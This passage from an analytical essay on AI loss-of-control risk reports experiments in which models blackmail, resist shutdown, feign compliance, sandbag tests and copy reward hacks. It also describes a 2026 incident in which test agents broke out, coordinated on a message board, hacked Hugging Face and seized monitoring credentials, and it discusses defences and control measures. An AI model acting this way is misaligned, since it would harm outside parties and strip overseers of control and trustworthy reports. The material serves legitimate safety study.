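In the waiting model, the risk of replacement makes an AI act early, but only if the AI cares about being replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of whether AI models care about this. In one scenario, a model working for a fictional company read in the company's emails about a plan to replace it, and some of the models tested resorted to blackmail to prevent it.

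*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study's results under different conditions. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was enough on its own to produce harmful actions. The goal conflict led models to leak confidential documents. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test.

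Such scenarios are contrived, and their results may not carry over to real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the behaviour but has serious flaws. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the experiment.

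Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was in a test, which suggests that an artificial setting can also make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said and did not control what it believed. A model already inclined to blackmail might have been more likely to write that the situation was real.

In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the threat directly by putting 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asked the model to make a decision about itself, such as accepting a shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. The models resisted in 26 per cent of runs, and in 70 per cent of those the shutdown or other requested step never happened. "Resisted" here includes arguing and stalling as well as acting to block the decision.

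For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers also weakened one pressure at a time. When the model faced restrictions instead of deletion, it blocked the outcome in 12 per cent of runs, down from 24 per cent. The other seven changes had smaller effects. This supports the waiting model's assumption that an AI with more to lose from replacement has more reason to act.

Fear of deletion does not explain all the resistance. Models sometimes said they were protecting their task, and different changes to the scenario reduced that kind of resistance. A model that resists to protect its task might accept a successor that would do it equally well.

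In 43 per cent of the cases of resistance, the model appeared to cooperate in conversation but never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken. People could have caught these cases early, but only by reading the computer's log.

### Results on later models

Newer models often do better on such tests. In *SurvAIval*, resistance ranged from 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4 per cent for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Anthropic had considered whether its training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail. If it had, different training might remove it.

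A good score can also mean that a model has recognised the test. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested, according to an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

Lynch and colleagues also tried new scenarios. In one, a model working at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment on an AI model but could not persuade its colleagues to stop. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid their interference in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered openly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced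 failures and adjusted them to particular models, so these figures show that the behaviour recurs but can't be used to rank the models.

Newer models would get the same lower scores whether they really mind replacement less or have only learned to hide their objections. In the first case, bids for power of every kind become less likely. In the second, people will see fewer premature attempts, but the danger of a decisive strike remains.

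### Whether misconduct spreads

One AI's failed bid for power is more dangerous if other AIs join in. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments on how misconduct spreads, with 20,111 AI agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and a correct program always failed it. The agent could stay honest by submitting a correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade.

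In some experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several of the experiments, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then rejected after an audit | 68% |
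| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |

The accepted label had much the same effect as a coup leader's broadcast, because each agent learned from it what the others could get away with. But the agents also learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass the faulty test, which all the honest programs failed. That may be why a third of them cheated even after a reviewer had judged the cheat.

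Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That comparison is less well controlled than the ones in the table, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and did not choose which other agents had cheating neighbours. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

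The effect varied greatly between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw one. Claude's result may not hold for every Claude model or every setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

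### From copying to conspiracy

These agents copied one another without a common plan, and the habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents were given a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

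Copies of the same model also made different choices. In the first round of one team experiment, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. The technology site tbreak reports a similar split in a Google DeepMind study of 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on mathematical problems. One copy found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other copies examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting.

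This counts against the idea that identical AIs could coordinate a bid for power without exchanging messages. If a third of the copies act and the rest hold back or report them, people are likely to see small failures first. But a shared goal of taking power might unite the copies more than a chance to cheat on a programming test.

The same results are less reassuring if an attempt to gain power has already begun. One overconfident AI could show others a method and persuade them that it works, so a premature attempt could grow into an open struggle. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives examples of agents coordinating outside the laboratory.

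### What a patient model would do

All these experiments measure small misdeeds in artificial settings. An agent could lose far more from a failed bid for power than from cheating on a programming test. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically without acting irresponsibly. A realistic test of whether a model would take over a government, for example, would require giving it a real chance to do so.

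A model that was waiting for a better chance of success would also do well on these tests. Researchers at UK AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos Preview, found no sabotage by three Anthropic models asked to help with AI research. They warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage the work only when it was confident of success, and that their tests might miss this.

Suppose developers give such a test to 100 models and discard every model that fails. Ninety are aligned and always pass. Five are misaligned and impulsive, and fail 90 per cent of the time. The other five are misaligned and patient, and always pass. On average, 90 aligned, 5 patient and 0.5 impulsive models remain. The share of models that are misaligned falls from 10 per cent to just under 6 per cent, but the share of misaligned models that are patient rises from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. In this example, testing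 makes a bid for power less likely overall, but any bid that still happens is more likely to be a decisive strike.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. In 12 of its 20 runs at the imaginary laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test, and it still secretly interfered in seven of those 12. A model that was hiding its objections until it could win would have behaved well in those runs. This is fairly good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro was not doing that, but it is not evidence about the models that passed.

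## What the 2026 incidents with AI agents showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. No human had told them to. Both companies kept timed records, so we have real figures for D, when people recognised what the agents were doing, and R, how long people then took to stop them. The incident is weaker evidence about N, the point of no return, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

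### From the first message to the public disclosure

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. A model must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and all times are in UTC.

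| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start leaving messages for one another in a shared software store inside OpenAI |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials in public view and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and are running their own commands there by 16:07 |
| 12 July | Agents extend their control to several groups of servers and copy private data |
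| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which AI model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at OpenAI at 12:03, and staff start stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. According to Hugging Face's own account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached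 was five datasets connected with hacking tests.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, probably on Monday 13 July, the day it shut the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dated the detection to earlier that week. Most of the damage had happened over the weekend, and about 44 per cent of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions took place on the Saturday. Several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody put them together in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

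By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI had carried out the attack, but neither it nor OpenAI knew that the AI was OpenAI's. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it found out that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them.

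Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing whose agents were attacking it, since cutting off an intruder's access works whoever the intruder is. But only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network for six more days. Attribution also has political consequences. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. For several days in July, a government that had to guess whose agents they were could easily have guessed wrong.

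### Ten weeks of earlier signs

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner what its agents were doing. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some of the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May.

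On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were using the software store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded and disabled the store. This time investigators found that the agents had made themselves its administrators. They rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

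The leaders who handled the outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it twice. The clues were scattered, as in Wohlstetter's account, but the on-call staff understood much of what was happening and still let it continue, which is closer to Betts's account. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, 69 days after the first note. That is longer than the 14 days a typical human intruder goes unnoticed, but shorter than the 122 days for spies.

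Pausing one test delays a company's research by a few days. Under the rule for false alarms, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds C/L, so even a small chance that the agents were out of control would have justified a pause in June. The staff on call may never have thought about the decision that way, since hacking by a model during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working.

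The agents' earlier activity was less of a single plan than news coverage has made it sound. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) dates their probing of Hugging Face to 13 May. OpenAI confirms that an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face login that day and that other agents created files on the platform on 26 May, but it has found no evidence linking the 26 May episode to the July attack. Agents seem to have come up with the same idea more than once, when they got stuck on different tasks.

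### How late the response was

Nobody lost control of AI for good in July, so there is no N for the event as a whole. The sum W = N − (D + R) still works for smaller losses if N is the moment of the loss. Start the clock at 16:01 on 8 July, with the first message on the new board. The agents obtained Hugging Face's first secrets 2.5 days later. OpenAI's alert came on day 10.8, and its staff began stopping the test 0.2 days after that. To prevent the theft, OpenAI therefore had

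W = 2.5 − (10.8 + 0.2) = −8.5 days

Hugging Face had shut the agents out by day 4.9, so it was 2.4 days late.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI systems that read its models' written reasoning and alert staff to anything worrying. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. If staff had then taken the same five and a half hours to start stopping the test, W would have been at least 18 hours instead of −8.5 days.

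The company made this estimate itself, in hindsight. It also assumes that the staff would have acted on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June. And the July agents were easy to monitor because they wrote down what they were doing and did little to disguise their reasoning. An AI that wanted to deceive people might be less open.

On 19 July, OpenAI was alerted hours before its agents took over a server, but it responded too late to prevent this. The alarm went off at 12:03. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 15:59, nearly four hours after the alarm, they took full control of a server in the research network, and soon afterwards they had administrator access to the whole cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

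Stopping the agents completely also took much longer than starting to stop them. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, it found one more version still running with little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI had built this model, owned the computers and was searching for it. Finding copies that an AI had deliberately hidden on other people's machines would probably take far longer.

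### How the agents worked together

Soldiers tend to join a coup when they expect others to join, and many of the agents followed one another in a similar way. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, more than 90 per cent were. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents understood that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

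The messages went unnoticed even though they were not well hidden, so hardly anyone can have been looking. Sending many messages puts plotters at risk only if somebody reads them. If each of the 70,000 messages had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting someone, the agents would almost certainly have been exposed. For them to have even a 50 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance per message had to be about one in 100,000.

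The incident also bears on whether similar AIs would cooperate, which Hubinger and Shah argued about. About 95 per cent of these agents were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with different tasks shared tools, divided up the work and took orders from coordinators. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test but might teach the others something. One long-running agent handed its research to a newer agent that had the same task and more time.

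But this loyalty had limits. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little time left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so many of the agents that "sacrificed" themselves had little to lose. Agents got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. After cases of impersonation, agents invented a way to sign their messages. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so, and thinks this training led them to cooperate in other situations too. Agents trained separately by rival companies might be less willing to help one another.

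At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, without having decided to. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them but could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The worst of the attack therefore ended partly because of an unexplained event, a week before OpenAI knew about the attack.

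Stopping those agents did not remove the key material they had stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found it and used it to get administrator access again. This did not require a shared plan or any contact between the two groups. In a bid for power, deleting the AI responsible might likewise leave its stolen access in place for another AI to find.

### What the investigators could check

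Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. It also left out the question most important to someone worried about takeover, which is whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

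OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They needed that access because there were too many records for three people to read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and the contents of the message board. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They could not question the research model.

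This is a small, early case of the reliance on AI checkers that Christiano describes. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, so their figures for how much activity they captured are fairly reliable, but their account of what the agents were thinking depends more on extracts that Sol chose.

Every account agrees about the agents' motive, though. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had got the codes, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

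Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had broken in mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had thought they did it to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not make the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their codes on the first night and received full marks.

The evidence on concealment is less clear. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, all small and obvious trials. But OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two accounts may refer to different records, but neither explains the difference. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, but a false record would mislead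 a human reader just as well.

### Smaller incidents

Other incidents in 2026 came to light in different ways. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a security alert exposed an agent that was deceiving outside people. The public learned only months later that OpenAI's agents had been using an old German wiki. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI described a separate case in which it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

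The wiki case shows that D can differ from one group to another. A company may recognise an incident long before governments, rivals or the public can do anything about it, and some responses, such as new laws, have to wait until the last of these groups can act. If stopping an AI's bid for power required governments to act together, a developer that took months to tell them would add those months to everyone else's D.

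We also know only about incidents that somebody found. While reviewing its records in late July, OpenAI discovered that agents had used exposed logins on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests. Nobody had noticed this at the time, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 28 July in an update to its first public statement. Companies that have never searched their records in this way cannot conclude much from having found no incidents.

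### How far July went towards a takeover

Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion than the joint report. She regards what happened in July as more than 50 per cent of the way to an AI takeover, and fears that people will never get a clearer warning. She describes a danger that starts with a rogue deployment inside an AI company and ends with AIs controlling the company.

An AI company is an attractive place for a misaligned AI to start a bid for power because it has the computers, the models and the means of making new models. The table breaks a bid that starts there into steps and compares each step with what happened in July.

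| Step towards control of the company | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Agents work together without the staff understanding it | About 1,200 did so for days |
| They take over the computers around them | They became administrators of one research cluster |
| They disable or deceive whoever is watching | They obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, but only after it had raised the alarm |
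| Their access outlasts the first agents | Agents from another model reused stolen keys, until OpenAI cut them off |
| They shape the training of later models | OpenAI's report describes no deliberate attempt |
| They direct the company's money, staff and decisions | OpenAI's report describes no attempt |

The agents completed or partly completed four of the six steps on this list, so "more than 50 per cent" reasonably describes how far they got, but it should not be read as a probability of success. If the last two steps each had a one-in-ten chance of success, agents that had completed the first four would still succeed only once in a hundred tries. Humans also still had considerable means of fighting back. The models were running on OpenAI's computers, where staff could switch them off once they understood the problem, and the company's report describes no theft of a model.

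But the steps are not independent. Agents that can take over a research cluster already have some of the access they would need to interfere with training, and the agents in July may have lacked only a reason to try. Some influence on later models happened by accident. The research model was partly trained while an earlier message board was open, and the training rewarded some agents for getting round the limits of their tasks. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

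A fairly strong argument supports Cotra's fear about warnings. The July agents drew human attention because they had little reason to avoid it. They crashed a service, set off alarms and made thousands of failed attempts. A model seeking power would have a reason to avoid attention. OpenAI is also fixing the weaknesses that let outsiders see what the July agents did, so careless agents may now fail inside the company, where outsiders are less likely to notice, while careful ones get further before anyone sees them.

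Two things count against her argument. The experiments on self-knowledge found that current models are still overconfident, so some of those that want power may try to take it too early and fail in public. People have also already learned something from the July incident. OpenAI, which calls it a "warning shot", locked away the research model and delayed some training. If those changes last, D should be shorter next time. A clearer warning may still come, though perhaps from a company that has not made those changes.

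### Whether the agents went rogue

Many reports, including *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), used the word "rogue". Critics think the word is misleading because it suggests an AI that has turned against people. The July agents were pursuing a score on a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face observed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it made every potentially destructive request to the company's cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) went further and concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking.

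Later evidence contradicts that last claim. The agents knew they were breaking rules, even if they wished nobody harm. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login, called this "arguably unauthorized", and kept reasoning towards its goal.

OpenAI had started the runs on purpose, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, but it then lost track of what they were doing. This failure is less dramatic than an escape, but it may be harder to spot, because a security team that checks for unknown programs will find only programs that are supposed to be there.

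The critics mainly argue that wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting power. Barak's view that current models' failures stay "bounded", or connected to the task, partly fits what happened in July, because everything the agents did began with the test. But it fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour, in which agents collect a good deal of power without having to value it for its own sake.

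The agents still collected access for a narrow purpose. The coordinator that had organised much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test, and it appeared to turn away from the attack when other agents found no connection. An AI that wanted lasting control would have valued the access whether or not it helped with the test. This supports Thorstad's point that an AI can seek some power without seeking anywhere near enough to disempower humanity.

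OpenAI adds that the setting was unusual. Repeating the test with the instructions and software it gives customers could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the products people use, but less so about models running inside an AI company, where the most capable ones run first and, in July, ran with fewer safeguards.

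## Which defences help in which case

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have exposed the July agents before they broke into Hugging Face. It would do less against an AI that knew how to avoid it, and nothing against one that had already taken power. A defence can help people recognise an attempt sooner, respond faster, or delay the point of no return. How much each helps depends on the form the attempt takes.

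| Pattern | Recognise it sooner (D) | Respond faster (R) | Delay the point of no return (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strike | Helps only if people find the preparations | Hardly helps | Helps most: limits on AI capability, pandemic defence, backups that survive the first blow |
| Quiet capture | Helps a lot: outside assessors, safe ways for staff to report concerns | Helps if someone still has the authority to take decisions back | Helps a lot: people who can run essential systems without AI |
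| Open struggle | Helps mainly by identifying the attacker | Helps most: rehearsed shutdowns, agreed plans, secure communications | Helps: backup systems, knowing where the computing power is |
| Premature attempt | Helps: monitoring, reports of near-misses | Helps: automatic limits on agents, quick shutdown | Helps if people act on the failure before a stronger AI tries |

### Surviving the first blow

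Suppose an AI prepares for 200 days and strikes on day 200, which is also the point of no return (N). People recognise the attempt that day and need 10 days to respond, so their margin, W, is 200 − (200 + 10), or −10 days. If drills cut the response to one day, W is still −1. But if hospitals, power companies and armies could keep working for 30 days after the strike, N would move to day 230, and people would have 20 days to spare even with the 10-day response. The strike would then have turned into an open struggle, as the attack on Pearl Harbor did because the carriers and shipyards survived.

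Physical protections also work when nobody knows who is behind an attack. A good mask protects its wearer from an engineered virus whether a terrorist or an AI designed it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities suggested by a crisis game at RAND, an American research organisation. Governments could also stockpile protective equipment, plan vaccine deliveries, test sewage for new viruses, and clean the air in public buildings with filters or ultraviolet light. They have done surprisingly little of this since COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths.

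These measures protect people from the weapon but don't affect the AI. Survivors of Sable's virus would still have helped Sable grow stronger. Defenders also have to guess which weapon to prepare for, since masks don't help against an attack on the power grid.

A more ambitious idea is to protect infrastructure so well that even a superintelligent AI could not do catastrophic harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on designing such safeguards. If the safeguards worked, they would also stop a rogue state or a single company from using an obedient AI to seize power, and models that anyone can download would no longer threaten humanity's survival. But defenders would have to protect every system an attacker might choose, even against methods nobody has thought of. Hardening is more likely to work if the AI is somewhat more capable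 than people than if it is far more capable.

### Limits on capability

Bostrom's decisive strike requires an AI that far exceeds the rest of civilisation, so the most direct defence is not to build one. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a version of this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on the limits together, and each increase in capability would require safeguards first.

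Limiting a hidden AI's capability might make a premature attempt at power more likely and a decisive strike less likely. In the waiting model, with k at 0.5 and a replacement rate of 0.1, the AI waits 3.6 years for an 83 per cent chance of success. If a limit on capability keeps that chance from ever rising above 40 per cent, the AI reaches the ceiling after about a year and gains nothing by waiting longer, so it should act then or not at all. The limit roughly halves its chance of winning and brings any attempt forward.

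The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would change over time. An AI that expected the next limit to be higher would have a reason to wait for it and to make the safeguards look adequate. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the safeguard testing.

Any limit needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n words that actually came next, then

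perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave the two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. This last objection is particularly serious for anyone worried about takeover, because a limit on text prediction alone could encourage more of the kind of training that rewarded some of the July agents for getting round the limits of their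 tasks.

Companies would also have to keep the agreement when a rival might be breaking it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore possible AI futures. Over four years, the people running the game saw races between developers destabilise the simulated world, and found that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Aligning the interests of companies and countries was difficult even in a game, where players risk nothing by cooperating, so real governments may find it harder still.

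### Deterrence between states

A government that doubts its rivals' promises could threaten to sabotage their most dangerous projects. In one version of this idea, known as mutual assured AI malfunction, deterrence works as follows:

1. A government sees that a rival is close to building an AI that could dominate the world or escape control.
2. It can sabotage the project, by hacking the training run or, as a last resort, by attacking the data centres.
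3. The rival knows this, so it does not try to build such an AI.

The threat of sabotage could prevent a decisive strike by deterring states from building an AI capable of one, but it would do little to restrain a misaligned AI that had already hidden copies elsewhere. Deterrence also requires governments to know how close their rivals are to building such an AI, and a foreign spy would probably miss an event like Agent-4 secretly corrupting its successor in *AI 2027*. A government that fears sabotage may scatter and conceal its data centres, which would make it harder for anyone to notice a misaligned AI inside them.

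Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that relies less on judging a rival's progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever path the technology takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It would help a country withstand an attack, but would not stop anyone from building an AI strong enough to win with its first attack.

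### Outside assessors

In a quiet capture, there is no initial attack to survive. People need someone who can tell, without relying on the AI or its developer, how much authority they have handed over.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

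METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Assessors already working there in late May might have learned about the agents' notes when OpenAI's own staff did. They would also have had less reason than the staff to let a test continue to avoid delaying the company's research.

Before these agreements, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended that the American government put its own auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. It also recommended that officials regularly interview the companies' employees and run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

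Their fictional scenario shows what such people might need to catch. A company lets an AI do much of its research, and the AI wins employees' trust with useful discoveries. It then helps its allies argue that they should have more power and that colleagues who want stronger safeguards should not be trusted. Some employees are frightened but don't know whom to tell. Evaluators have seen the AI deceive people only in ways that seemed unmotivated, and they don't think they could tell if it had a longer-term plan. An auditor who looked only at test results would miss much of this, but one who talked to the staff might notice who was gaining influence and why.

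OpenAI's four assessors may not all check for the same problem, because each works within an agreed scope. If each would miss a particular problem 30 per cent of the time, and all four examined everything and made independent mistakes, they would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if only one covers the area where the problem is, the chance of missing it is still 30 per cent, and if none does, they are unlikely to find it.

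Critics also complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known assessors, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Such firms know more about network intruders but may have less experience testing whether a model is deceiving its developers, so a company could reasonably use both kinds of assessor.

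Researchers in a field called AI control also develop ways to oversee a model that may be working against its overseers.

### Models that never leave the company

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe it is safe to release their companies' strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An unreleased model is harder for criminals to misuse, but fewer people can see how it behaves. When a company releases a model, customers, rivals and independent researchers try it in ways the developer never considered. Hugging Face noticed July's attack before OpenAI did, because the agents had left OpenAI's network and entered Hugging Face's. A model that quietly biased its developer's research might never touch an outsider's computer. Governments would also have to base their estimates of the danger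 on weaker, public models, so they might think the point of no return was years away when it was much closer.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Such a model could still influence the training of its successors. If companies stop releasing their strongest models, assessors with internal access become much more important, because they may be the only outsiders who can see those models.

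### People who can still do the work

Assessors can report that people are losing control, but somebody must still be able to take it back, as Ukraine's power workers did by hand in 2015. The managers of a tax office that had relied on AI for ten years might find that nobody remembered how to assess a complicated return.

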